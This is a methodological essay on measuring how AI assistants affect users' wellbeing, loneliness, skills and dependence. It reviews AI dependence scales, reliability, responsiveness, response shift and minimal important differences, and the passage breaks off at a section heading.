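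The Inventory of Thriving has a similar gap. Its statements about control are about other people making decisions for the respondent, so a person who hands most decisions to an AI assistant can truthfully say that other people don't decide for them. The statements about skills are about whether respondents use their abilities every day, and a programmer who spends the day checking AI-written code may agree with them while forgetting how to write code.

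Almost none of these scales measure time spent with other people, because they mostly ask about feelings. The South Korean user who talked to Claude instead of a friend may not have felt lonely until the friendship was over. The Colombian worker's evening with their mother might not change a loneliness score if the worker was not lonely to begin with. A question about how many evenings people spent with friends or family in the past week would capture both cases.

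A general wellbeing scale can detect effects it doesn't list, including ones no researcher foresaw, if they eventually change how people feel about their lives. People without an assistant can answer it too, so it works in a randomised trial. But that change may take a long time. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided might feel fine until the first exam without AI, and the study may have ended by then. A single lost skill may also barely move a score that reflects the student's health, money and love life.

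A sensible study would keep a general scale and add a few questions about competence, judgement and time with others, worded so that both groups in a trial can answer them. For example, someone who has never used an assistant can still answer "How confident are you that you could write a difficult email without help?" But people's confidence may not match their ability. One student told Anthropic they got excellent grades by memorising answers from AI, without really learning the material. This student had noticed the problem, but others may not, so a study of competence also needs a test that people take without the assistant.

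### The scales made for AI use

Researchers have often filled such gaps by writing their own questions for each study. *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023) reviewed 32 studies of mental health chatbots, all from before mid-2021, and counted 203 instruments. About three quarters appeared in only one study. Researchers cited no evidence of validity for more than half of the instruments, and they had made or adapted most of those for their own study.

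The scales for today's assistants have more statistical support, but most measure dependence. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the CAIDS, a 20-question scale for Chinese students. *LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-question scale of the same name. *Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents the AIDep-22, a 22-question scale for students' academic use. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026), a conference abstract, describes the shortest scale, which has five questions and covers only emotional dependence on chatbots.

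All four teams used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. They also report how consistent the answers are, usually as Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Origin of the questions | Sample | Parts | Cronbach's alpha | Interviews with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIDS | Addiction scales and interviews | 547 and 687 Chinese students | Uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification, negative impact | 0.88 to 0.94 for the parts | 31 highly dependent students, before writing |
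| LLM-D12 | The developers' own theory | 526 UK adults | Instrumental dependency, relationship dependency | 0.84 and 0.91 | None |
| AIDep-22 | Theories of addiction, technology use and mental effort | Two samples of 400 Chinese students | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | 0.87 | Cognitive interviews, after writing |
| Emotional dependence scale | Not stated in the abstract | 5,855 people | One | "Strong", with no figure | None mentioned |

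The CAIDS has the best claim to be based on users' own accounts, but its interviews were designed around dependence. Chen and colleagues asked 64 students to rate how dependent they felt on a scale from 1 to 9, then interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They based the interview outline on a model of addiction and on research into problematic internet use. Students who were helped by AI, or harmed by it without feeling dependent, had no part in deciding what the scale should cover.

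Even so, the interviews turned up two themes that older addiction scales lack or treat lightly: virtual intimacy and cognitive outsourcing, in which students leave their thinking to the AI. The researchers wrote 51 questions on eight themes, then removed those that did not fit the statistical pattern, which left 20 questions in four groups. The scale lost some of what was new in it, because intimacy no longer had its own group and loss of mental effort became one part of "negative impact", alongside conflicts with other people and activities.

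To develop the LLM-D12, Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 questions based on their own earlier theoretical work, and two of the researchers judged whether the questions looked suitable. They tested the wording in a pilot survey of 27 people but did not ask participants what dependence meant to them. The instrumental half of the questionnaire covers, for example, whether people feel less confident deciding without the model and turn to it even for decisions they could make alone. The relationship half covers whether they tell it about their private life, treat it as a companion and feel less alone because of it.

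The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 questions adapted from the psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder. They cover problems such as preoccupation with ChatGPT, distress without it, and failed attempts to cut down. The AI-Interaction Positivity Scale, an exception to the focus on harm, measures people's positive feelings and thoughts while they interact with AI and is available in German and English (University of Macau, 2025). Its developer calls this "AI well-being", but the scale does not cover the rest of the user's life.

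*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also measured benefits. They adapted a scale of online social support and tested it on 1,090 people in China. The 26 questions they kept cover emotional support, companionship, information and practical help from AI, with alphas between 0.83 and 0.90 for the four parts. The scale covers more of what Anthropic's interviewees valued than any dependence scale does. But it measures only what people think they get from AI, so they measured wellbeing separately with the short Warwick-Edinburgh scale.

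Nearly all of these questionnaires make sense only for people who use an assistant. Someone who has no assistant can't meaningfully answer an item like "I feel uneasy without it." A trial that gives half its participants access therefore can't use these scales as its main outcome, because they can't compare the two groups. The scales may help explain why some users do worse than others.

### Is a work tool like an addiction?

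Many of these scales are based on a model of addiction with six components: thinking about the activity constantly, using it to change one's mood, needing more and more of it, feeling bad without it, coming into conflict with others over it, and relapsing after trying to stop. These criteria may describe a gambler well, but they can also make ordinary work look like addiction, as with an accountant who thinks about spreadsheets all day, uses them more each year and gets upset when the software crashes.

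*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that most scales took their criteria wholesale from research on addictive behaviour. Researchers adapted scales written for social media, smartphones and computers, and one study borrowed seven questions from a fast-food addiction scale. These scales are built on the assumption that heavy AI use has the structure of an addiction, so high scores can't show that it does.

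The review also found that scales often combined different things in one score. One set of questions combined difficulty in stopping with seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend and preferring it as a source of information. Another widely reused scale, the Dependence on AI Scale, includes questions about concern for one's image and fear of becoming obsolete. A translator who rarely uses AI but fears for their job could score high on those questions.

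*People are not becoming "AIholic"* questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept. It counts at least four scales modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and compares the concept with earlier cases in which researchers treated everyday behaviour as an illness. On this view, an addiction scale can classify ordinary use as addiction.

However, some users describe their own behaviour as an addiction. Researchers at the University of British Columbia examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that people could not stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, and saw their work or studies suffer. The researchers chose the posts because of the word "addicted", so they can't show how common these problems are. But the posts are good evidence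 that a questionnaire should ask about loss of control, whether or not the condition is eventually called an addiction.

The posts showed three main patterns: fantasy role play, emotional attachment and endless question-and-answer sessions. A single addiction score would hide the differences between them. The LLM-D12 partly avoids this by scoring instrumental dependency, such as relying on an assistant for work decisions, separately from relationship dependency, such as confiding in it. In the UK sample, a two-factor model fitted the answers much better than a one-factor model. Instrumental dependency was more closely associated with trust in the LLM, and relationship dependency was higher among people who used voice as well as text.

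Yankouskaya and colleagues also argue that AI dependence is not just another digital addiction, because the questions they had to drop resembled the symptoms of internet addiction. But the wording of those questions may have been the problem. All seven that failed the first quality check were reverse-worded, so that agreement meant less dependence, as in "I spend exactly the time I need", and people often answer reversed questions inconsistently. If the wording was the cause, the failure of these questions is weak evidence that AI dependence differs from internet addiction.

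More importantly, neither half of the LLM-D12 measures harm. Its developers say that dependence need not indicate dysfunction. A Ukrainian office worker who is mute told Anthropic about building a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends. This person might feel very uneasy without the assistant, as a wheelchair user might without their wheelchair. An Argentine user described turning to AI at three in the morning, when their wife was asleep and their psychologist was unavailable. On the LLM-D12, feeling less alone in that hour would count as dependency, although it may have been the main benefit.

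A better questionnaire would separate reliance, loss of control and consequences. It could ask how often people use an assistant for decisions, whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they have neglected work, sleep or other people. Someone who reported high reliance but no loss of control or bad consequences would probably be using the tool successfully. Wu and colleagues partly make this separation by measuring loss of control on its own, because a student may use AI intensively for one project and still be able to stop. However, their scale gives students a higher dependence score if they feel calm and relaxed when studying with AI.

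### Why a high alpha is not enough

Papers on new scales usually give Cronbach's alpha a prominent place. If a scale has *k* questions and the average correlation between pairs of answers is *r*, then, for questions on a common scale of measurement, alpha is

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula does not account for what the questions mean. If the average correlation between questions is a modest 0.3, alpha is 0.68 with five questions, which many researchers would consider too low. With 20 questions it rises to 0.90, which they would call excellent, even though the questions are no more closely related.

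Asking almost the same question twice also raises alpha. Two of the six relationship questions in the LLM-D12 are about the model helping people feel less alone, one when they need to talk to someone and the other by reducing their need to talk to others. These two have the strongest links to the relationship score, as one would expect from their similarity. The second also combines two questions in one, so a person who feels less alone but needs to talk to others as much as ever has no good way to answer it.

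Alpha also depends on the sample, even when the questions are the same. Chen and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the total score on the 20-question CAIDS in one sample of students and 0.96 in two others.

Terwee and colleagues point out that researchers can measure an incomplete or incorrect concept very reliably. They therefore recommend checking content validity before statistical structure. A developer who starts with the statistics and deletes every question that fits poorly with the rest will raise alpha, but may delete the only question about a distinct and important effect.

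A high Cronbach's alpha may be the wrong goal for a measure of overall wellbeing, because the components of wellbeing can move in opposite directions. It would be better to report separate scores for mood, competence and relationships, and to expect internal consistency only within each.

### Do the questions mean the same to everyone?

In the review by Dagnino and colleagues, 17 of the 37 studies came from China and 20 sampled college or university students. The participants in the CAIDS studies were aged 17 to 28. The LLM-D12 sample was British and no older than 45, and it included only people who used a language model almost daily or said they depended on it significantly. Researchers know very little about how a retired person, or someone who opens an assistant twice a month, would understand these questions.

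*Differential item functioning* (DIF) occurs when people with the same level of the concept being measured answer a question differently because they belong to different groups. For example, a British student may be more reluctant than an equally dependent Chinese student to agree that they share their private life with an assistant, because the translation is slightly stronger than the original or because customs about privacy differ. If one question on a scale from 1 to 6 scores a point lower in Britain, the total barely changes, but five such questions create a five-point gap between equally dependent groups, which a careless reader will mistake for a national difference in dependence.

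To look for DIF, researchers compare people from different groups who have similar total scores, and flag any question the groups still answer differently. A related check, called measurement invariance, tests whether answers depend on the underlying concept in the same way in each group. Before comparing averages, researchers need to know both that the questions belong together and that they are equally easy to agree with in each group.

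Wei and colleagues report such invariance for their five questions across sex and stage of schooling. Chen and colleagues include a heading for invariance tests but report none. They found that male students scored higher than female students, and students from richer families higher than those from poorer ones. Rural students scored higher than urban ones only on negative impact. Any of these differences may be real, but they could also reflect differences in how groups answer the questions. For instance, male students might find it easier to admit that they can't stop using a piece of software.

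These tests compare each question with the others, so they can miss a change that affects all of them. If every question in a translated scale sounds a little harsher, the total scores shift with the individual answers and the tests don't detect the problem. Interviews can reveal it, which is one reason COSMIN advises checking content validity again in each new population. Developers who interview people in only one region may also leave out topics that matter elsewhere. Among the people Anthropic interviewed, worries about losing the ability to think were more common in East Asia than in the world as a whole, while worries about surveillance were much less common there.

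The short UCLA scale originally offered three answers, from "hardly ever" to "often", but Chen and colleagues used five, from "never" to "always". Their averages therefore can't be compared directly with those from studies that used the original version.

In a trial, the most important comparison is between people with an AI assistant and people without one. Those with an assistant may count it as companionship, just as they might count it as "someone to talk to". The short UCLA loneliness scale has only three questions, which gives researchers little to match people on, so a differential item functioning (DIF) test would probably not settle whether people became less lonely or interpreted "companionship" more broadly. A study could avoid much of this confusion by asking separately about companionship from people and from AI.

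## Would a questionnaire register a real change, and only a real change?

Most studies of how AI assistants affect people depend on measuring change. Researchers measure loneliness or confidence, give some participants an assistant for a few weeks, and measure again. Even a questionnaire that asks about the right things can miss a real change or register one that didn't happen.

*The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) treats responsiveness, the ability to detect change, as a kind of validity. Responsiveness concerns the difference between two scores from the same person, whereas ordinary validity concerns a single score.

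### How a scale can separate people but miss change

A statement like "I am a lonely person" distinguishes lonely people from others well, since lonely people mostly agree with it and others mostly don't. But someone who has felt much less lonely for the past four weeks may still agree, because four weeks rarely change how people see themselves.

Some AI dependence scales use similar wording. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes statements from the AIDep-22, a 22-question scale for Chinese students. One is about feeling uneasy without AI, and another is about trying to use it less but having "never succeeded for long". Neither specifies a time period, so a student who cut down three weeks ago could still honestly agree with both.

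A long recall period can also hide a change. Suppose a user's loneliness stays at 20 points for months, then falls steadily to 10 over four weeks of using an assistant. A question about the past day would then show the whole drop, but one about the past month would at best reflect the month's average, about 15, and show only half the drop.

Healthy users' scores may also have little room to improve. Chen and colleagues gave Chinese students an anxiety questionnaire with answers from 1 (never) to 4 (almost always). The average score was 1.72, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 0.71. The average was therefore only about one standard deviation above the lowest possible score, and many students scored even lower. If an assistant made all the students calmer, the scores of those already near the minimum could hardly fall.

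### Three ways to express responsiveness as a number

Researchers often summarise responsiveness with one of three statistics. Suppose 100 people answer a wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, before and after using an assistant for eight weeks. Their starting scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 10. On average they gain 4 points, and the SD of their individual changes is 8. Among people whose wellbeing stayed the same, the SD of changes is 5.5. The minimal important difference is 5 points.

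| Statistic | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised effect size | Mean change ÷ SD of starting scores | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 |
| Standardised response mean | Mean change ÷ SD of changes | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 |
| Guyatt's responsiveness index | Minimal important difference ÷ SD of changes in people who stayed the same | 5 ÷ 5.5 = 0.91 |

The effect size depends on who takes part. If the researchers had recruited people with more similar wellbeing, so that starting scores had an SD of 5, the same 4-point gain would give an effect size of 0.80. The standardised response mean is high when nearly everyone gains about the same amount. Guyatt's index compares a change worth detecting, rather than the observed gain, with the ordinary fluctuation in people who haven't changed.

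### Why COSMIN asks for a prediction

The panel of 43 experts behind COSMIN's 2010 checklist rejected the common practice of treating an effect size above 0.8 as proof that an instrument is responsive. The panel held that the effect size and the standardised response mean measure how much people changed, not how well the instrument captured the change. It also rejected Guyatt's index, because the minimal important difference helps readers interpret a change but doesn't show that the change is real.

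In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of talking to a chatbot for four weeks. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. We can't tell from this result alone whether the conditions made no difference or the scales weren't sensitive enough to detect one.

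COSMIN asks researchers to predict, before they collect data, how scores should change and by how much. For example, researchers testing two questionnaires about living with poor sight predicted that changes in the scores would correlate more strongly with changes on another vision questionnaire than with changes in measured eyesight. *COSMIN Study Design checklist for Patient-reported outcome measurement instruments* (Mokkink, Prinsen and colleagues, 2019) gives such studies its top rating if they include at least 100 people, some of whom are likely to change, and state the expected direction and strength of each correlation.

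Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that effect sizes do allow a fair comparison between instruments. If the same patients answer two questionnaires on the same days, the treatment is identical, so any difference in effect size must come from the questionnaires. Angst also considered COSMIN's alternative arbitrary, because researchers choose which predictions to test and how many. For example, correlations of 0.71 and 0.60 would confirm a prediction that one correlation will exceed another by at least 0.1, but so would correlations of 0.99 and 0.01.

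In a reply published with the article, four members of the COSMIN group described three instruments that measure the same concept before and after a treatment expected to have a moderate effect. The instruments give effect sizes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. Angst's reasoning would favour the instrument with 0.80, but the COSMIN members preferred the one with 0.40, because the instrument with the higher figure may be registering change in people who haven't changed. They accepted effect sizes as evidence of responsiveness if researchers state the expected size in advance.

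The reply is convincing for studies of AI use, because when participants know they have been given an assistant, the questionnaire whose answers are most influenced by their hopes could produce the largest effect size. But COSMIN's method is hard to apply directly, because nobody can yet say how much an assistant should change loneliness. Researchers could first test the scale on an event with more predictable effects, such as students moving to a new city alone. They could predict how much loneliness will rise, and check that it falls again among those who make friends.

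### How much change could be random error?

People rarely give exactly the same answers twice, even when nothing has changed. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) estimates the typical size of this random error in points on the scale. For the wellbeing questionnaire above, with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.85, it is

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.15 ≈ 3.9

A change is the difference between two scores, and each has its own error, so the typical error of a change is √2 times as large. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a range that covers 95% of people who haven't changed. The result is the *smallest detectable change* (SDC):

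SDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM ≈ 10.7

A rise in one user's score from 60 to 68 could easily be random error, although the user may really feel better. Even with a threshold of 10.7 points, a company monitoring a million users whose wellbeing stayed the same would get about 50,000 false alarms, half of them suggesting harm.

The formula needs a reliability figure that reflects how much answers vary from week to week. In *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires*, de Vet, Terwee and colleagues (2006) prefer the figure from giving the questionnaire twice to people who haven't changed. Cronbach's alpha can't show week-to-week variation, and the 2019 COSMIN checklist rates a measurement error calculated from alpha as inadequate.

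For Chen and colleagues' dependence scale, the CAIDS, the smallest detectable change (SDC) depends heavily on which sample's alpha is used. In one sample, the average answer on the six-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.98 and the alpha was 0.86, which would imply an SDC of about 1.0 point. With the same standard deviation, the alpha of 0.96 from their other samples would imply an SDC of about 0.5 points. Neither figure accounts for how far scores drift over a fortnight.

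A group average can reveal much smaller changes than an individual score can, because random errors in different people partly cancel out. Counting only this error, the SDC of an average is the individual SDC divided by the square root of the number of people, so with 100 people, 10.7 becomes about 1.1. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* reports that, on one part of a headache questionnaire, an individual had to improve by at least 21 points for the change to be distinguishable from error, while an improvement of just over 5 points was detectable in a group.

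This calculation is slightly too optimistic for a trial, because people also differ in how much they really change. In the example, individual changes have an SD of 8, so the margin of error is about 1.6 points for the average change among 100 people and about 2.2 points for the difference between two groups of 100. The average gain of 4 points would still be clearly detectable, though a gain of that size is far too small to detect in any one user.

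Averaging doesn't remove errors that shift everyone's score in the same direction. *Minimally important change and smallest detectable change of the OSTRC questionnaire* reports on 62 runners who rated their limitations the same at both assessments. On a questionnaire about their injuries, the smallest detectable change was about 35 points for one runner and 4.5 for the group average, yet the average fell by 7.7 points. Either the runners had improved without noticing, or something other than their injuries had changed their answers.

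### What is known about the scales made for AI use

Several AI scales have some retest evidence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, reports good retest reliability for the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which its developers tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The Turkish version of the LLM-D12 also gave satisfactory retest results. *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract by Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026), reports high retest reliability for a scale of attachment to AI but gives no figure.

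*Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* reports retesting 100 university students on their dependence on generative AI after four weeks. Some students' dependence could change in that time, especially if exams begin or the developer releases a better model. Low agreement between the two scores could then reflect a real change rather than an unreliable scale. Under COSMIN's standards, a retest study should therefore include evidence that respondents' dependence did not change between the tests.

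The evidence is weaker for two of the main student scales. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports "good stability" for retest reliability and cites the CAIDS and the AIDep-22 in the same sentence. However, Chen and colleagues' reliability analysis of the CAIDS contains only alpha and a comparison of one half of the questions with the other, and Wu and colleagues list no retest in the plan of their AIDep-22 study. The citations may refer only to the rest of He, Li and colleagues' sentence, which is about how the questions group together.

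Six searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the wider web in December 2026 turned up no study of whether an AI-specific scale registers change. These searches may have missed some, but He and colleagues, who screened 558 records on AI dependency in students, also call for more evidence on sensitivity to change. Dagnino and colleagues found that most researchers in this field have measured each person only once, which is one reason for the gap.

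Good retest results would not show that a questionnaire registers real change. A scale made up of statements about what sort of person someone is would give very stable scores, partly because people would keep giving the same answers after their lives had changed.

### Why scores move when wellbeing hasn't

Faulty memory can make a questionnaire show a change that didn't happen. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, patients recalled how healthy they had been at an earlier assessment. Their average recalled score was only 0.02 lower than the original, on a scale where 1 is full health. But more than a third gave a different answer about their usual activities than they had the first time. Patients with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to remember their health as worse than they had originally reported. A user who answers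 a questionnaire just after a comforting conversation may also misremember, and report a better week than they had.

The FDA suggests checking for recall errors by asking respondents which days they had in mind, or by comparing their answers about the past 7 days with their answers about the past 14. If memory is equally poor in both groups of a trial, the errors largely cancel when researchers compare the groups.

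If participants know which group they are in, their expectations don't cancel out, and these can bias answers against the assistant as well as for it. Someone who has read that chatbots make people lonely may report harm. The FDA notes that expectations can also depend on how long someone has been in a trial. By the final week, a participant may feel that they ought to be better. In a study of competence, researchers can at least hide each participant's group from the person who marks an essay written without AI.

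Answering the same questions repeatedly can also affect the scores. Participants may get bored and click through, or remember their earlier answers and try to be consistent. On performance tests, they may improve through practice. A comparison group helps as long as both groups answer equally often and with similar care, but people without the assistant may lose interest sooner.

A group's average score can improve without any individual changing if the worst-off users drop out. Suppose 100 users begin with an average loneliness score of 15 out of 30, and the 20 loneliest, who average 25, leave the study. The average among the remaining 80 is then 12.5. Comparing each remaining person's score with their own starting score removes this error, but it doesn't account for people who leave because they are getting worse. Users who find that an assistant makes them miserable may delete it and ignore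 the final questionnaire, so researchers should keep following people who stop using the assistant.

### When the person's own standard changes

Response shift is a harder problem, because the person answers honestly each time. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes changes in the person's standards (*recalibration*), in their priorities (*reprioritisation*) and in what they take the concept to mean (*reconceptualisation*).

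Suppose a copywriter rates her writing 7 out of 10 in January, when she compares herself with her colleagues. She then works for six months with an assistant that produces clean drafts in seconds. In July she writes as well without help as she did in January, but rates herself 5 because she now compares herself with the assistant. A researcher could mistake this change of standard for a loss of skill.

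She might instead have come to count whatever she produces with the assistant as her own competence, and rated herself 9 even if her unaided writing had got worse. Her concept of competence would then have changed, and the score would not show the decline. Or she might have decided that choosing between drafts matters more than writing them, and rated herself mainly on how well she chooses.

Whether researchers should correct for this depends on what they want to measure. The drop from 7 to 5 is a real change in how competent she feels, and may make her unhappy, but it is misleading as a measure of how well she writes. Medicine has the same difficulty. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* explains that patients may report a better life because they have adapted to a problem such as incontinence. Their relief can be real, but it doesn't show that a treatment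 has cured the incontinence.

The usual way to detect recalibration is the *then-test*. At the end of a study, participants rate themselves as they are now, then use their present judgement to rate how they were at the start. The method comes from education and training, according to *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II*. It suits settings where people may discover during a course how little they knew before it, so it is an obvious candidate for studies of assisted work.

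In July, the copywriter would rate her present writing 5 and, looking back, might also rate her January writing 5. The ordinary comparison subtracts her original January rating of 7 from her July rating, which gives a change of 5 − 7 = −2. The then-test subtracts her new rating of January instead, which gives 5 − 5 = 0, so her ability has stayed the same by her current standard. Her new rating of January minus her original one, also 5 − 7 = −2, estimates how far her standard has moved.

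This works only if she uses the same standard for both July ratings and accurately remembers her writing in January. Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues tested these assumptions with 24 cancer patients in Amsterdam, who answered seven questions before and after radiotherapy, typically about six weeks apart. The patients thought aloud, and the researchers recorded differences in how they understood each question, what they recalled, what they compared themselves with, and how they settled on an answer.

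The researchers found 382 differences between the first and final ratings, and 401 between the final ratings and the then-test, where there should have been far fewer. Differences in the standard of comparison, which matters most for recalibration, numbered 70 and 83 respectively. One woman rated her current quality of life 3 by comparing it with her life before cancer. Minutes later, she rated the week before radiotherapy 7 by comparing it with her current state.

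Patients also had trouble remembering their earlier answers accurately. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described it in a similar way, even though the interviewers had reminded patients of the first interview. The sample was small, and thinking aloud may itself change how people answer, so we can't use these counts to estimate how large the error would be in a trial. But they are a good reason not to treat the then-test as a correction. In the study of trauma patients, estimates of recall error and response shift agreed fairly closely, which suggests that some apparent response shift may be faulty memory.

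An unaided writing test in January and July would be better evidence of the copywriter's skill. Researchers could also ask her to rate the same few sample texts both times. If she gave the samples 7 in January and 5 in July, her standard probably rose.

### One look back or many short reports?

Researchers can rely much less on memory by asking people how they feel several times a day, usually through prompts on their phones. This is called *ecological momentary assessment*. A prompt might be "How lonely do you feel right now?" and take less than a minute to answer.

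| | Questionnaire about the past week | Several short reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within a day | Mostly lost | Visible, if prompts come often enough |
| A rare but severe episode | People may remember it | Easy to miss between prompts |
| Satisfaction with life or confidence in a skill | Well suited | Poorly suited to frequent questions |
| Main source of error | Memory and present mood | Missed prompts and hurried answers |
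| Burden over four weeks | Four forms, perhaps 8 minutes in all | 140 reports at five a day, over 2 hours in all |

Frequent reports could show that an assistant comforts someone at 10 p.m. but leaves them lonelier at midnight, which a weekly questionnaire would merge into a single answer. They can also give a more precise average. If any two of a person's reports have a correlation of only 0.3, the formula for Cronbach's alpha, with reports in place of questions, gives the average of 35 reports in a week a reliability of about 0.94. The real gain would be smaller, because reports from the same day tend to share that day's mood.

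Missed survey prompts can bias the result. People may ignore their phones while having dinner with friends, so the reports would over-represent time alone. If the assistant gives users a reason to keep their phones in hand at such times, the two groups in a trial will miss prompts at different moments. Asking someone five times a day whether they feel lonely may also make them think more about loneliness.

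Researchers can also shorten the recall period without frequent prompts. In an FDA example, patients think a symptom should be assessed over 30 days. Researchers could ask once about the whole period or average four weekly reports, depending on how well patients remember. For studies of AI use, a sensible compromise would be a weekly questionnaire throughout, with momentary reports only in the first and last weeks.

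The prompts should come at the same times for everyone. A developer could easily ask a question at the end of each conversation with its assistant, but people without the assistant would have no matching moment. Users' reports would then cluster just after their conversations, while the other group's would cover the whole day.

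## How large a change matters to the person?

Suppose a company gives 50,000 people an AI assistant, asks another 50,000 to go without, and compares the two groups on the WHO-5, the World Health Organization's five-question wellbeing scale. Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, and researchers multiply the total by four to get a score out of 100. The group with the assistant averages half a point more. If individual scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 20, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 trials. But one step on one question is worth 4 points, so the half-point difference would appear if one in eight people with the assistant moved up a single step and nobody else changed.

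With 100 people in each group, the company would have had almost no chance of detecting that half point. Statistical significance depends on both the number of participants and the size of the effect, so it can't show whether the effect is large enough to matter to anyone. Medical researchers developed the minimal important difference (MID) to answer that question.

### Where half a point came from

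*Measurement of health status: Ascertaining the minimal clinically important difference* (Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt, 1989) first defined the term as the smallest difference in score that patients perceive as beneficial and that would justify a change in their treatment, if side effects and cost allowed. To find it, the researchers compared changes in questionnaire scores with patients' overall ratings of how much they had changed. In three studies of people with chronic heart and lung disease, the smallest important change in breathlessness, fatigue or emotional function was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

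On a ten-question scale of this kind, half a point per question adds up to 5 points, which a patient could reach by moving one step on five questions. A later asthma study, *Determining a minimal important change in a disease-specific quality of life questionnaire*, found nearly the same figure, between 0.42 and 0.58 points per question, and about 1 point for a moderate change. It followed only 39 adults, so few of them can have improved or worsened slightly.

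Half a point is a larger share of the range on a question with fewer answers. With seven answers, it is a twelfth of the distance from the lowest to the highest. On the original three-answer version of the short UCLA Loneliness Scale, it would be a quarter.

### The anchor method, step by step

Suppose 200 people answer a wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, at the start of a study and again four weeks later. At the second session, they also answer an anchor question: "Compared with four weeks ago, how is your life going?" The researchers then group people by their answer to this question and calculate each group's average change in score.

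| Answer to the anchor question | People | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| A lot better | 20 | +13 |
| A little better | 50 | +6 |
| About the same | 90 | +1 |
| A little worse | 30 | −4 |
| A lot worse | 10 | −12 |

The MID depends most on people who changed a little. Those who felt a little better gained 6 points on average, so the simplest estimate for improvement is 6. People who felt the same also gained 1 point, perhaps because they had grown used to the questions. Subtracting that point gives an estimate of 5. A third approach is to find the cut-off that best separates people who felt a little better from people who felt the same.

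Researchers also have to decide what counts as "a little". *Assessing health status over time*, a study of people with chronic lung disease, used a 15-point rating from −7 to +7 and counted 2 and 3 as a minimal change and 1 as no change. Different boundaries would have put different patients in the minimal-change group and could have given a different MID.

An average also hides how much people within a group differ. If individual changes in the invented study have an SD of 8 in every group, about half of those who felt a little better gained less than 6 points, and about 27% of those who felt the same gained 6 or more. A threshold of 6 would misclassify all of these people. In the draft of its fourth guidance, on turning scores into trial results, the FDA acknowledges that any threshold will be wrong for some patients. It recommends a range of values that reflects most patients.

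The estimate is also uncertain. With 50 people who felt a little better, the margin of error is about 2.3 points either way, and with 20 it would be about 3.7. Many published estimates rest on even smaller groups. In *Distribution- and anchor-based methods to determine the minimally important difference*, a review of cancer research, 16 of the 43 studies that used anchors had fewer than 20 patients in their smallest anchor group.

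### What goes wrong with a weak anchor

A weak anchor tends to mix people who changed with people who didn't. If answers to the anchor question were unrelated to changes in wellbeing, every row of the table would show an average of about 2 points, the same as the invented study as a whole. The researchers would then report an MID of 2 and might describe trivial improvements as important.

The choice of anchor can greatly change the estimated MID. In *Half standard deviation estimate of the minimally important difference in HRQOL scores?*, Farivar, Liu and Hays (2004) tabulate results from 693 people with rheumatoid arthritis who completed the SF-36, a 36-question general health questionnaire. For its emotional wellbeing scale, the estimated MID was 0.39 SD when the anchor was the patients' own report and 0.05 SD when it was a small improvement in joint tenderness. Joint tenderness is a poor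 guide to whether someone's mood has noticeably improved, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how large an emotional change matters to patients.

Researchers therefore check how strongly the anchor correlates with changes in the score. The most common minimum correlation in the cancer review was 0.3, at which the anchor accounts for only 9% of the variation in those changes. Many of the studies set no minimum, and more than half relied on a single anchor. The FDA recommends using several anchors and giving more weight to the better ones.

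It also recommends that an anchor cover the same concept and period as the questionnaire, and that researchers test the anchor's wording in interviews. For a study of loneliness, a suitable anchor might be "How lonely have you been in the past week: not at all, mildly, moderately or severely?" Asking it at the beginning and end of the study would avoid making people remember how lonely they used to be. A star rating for the assistant would be a bad anchor, because people can enjoy a product that leaves them as lonely as before.

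A high correlation between the anchor and the questionnaire score can be misleading if people's expectations affect both. Someone who expects an assistant to help may report feeling "a little better" and also give more cheerful answers on the questionnaire. Researchers could reduce this problem by estimating the MID in a separate group that isn't testing an assistant, such as people who have recently moved to a new city.

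Instead of using anchors, researchers can show people short descriptions of two weeks in someone's life and ask whether the difference between them is important. This approach doesn't require anybody to change during the study. But people have to imagine the difference, and three more evenings alone may seem worse, or better, in a description than when they are lived.

### Half a standard deviation

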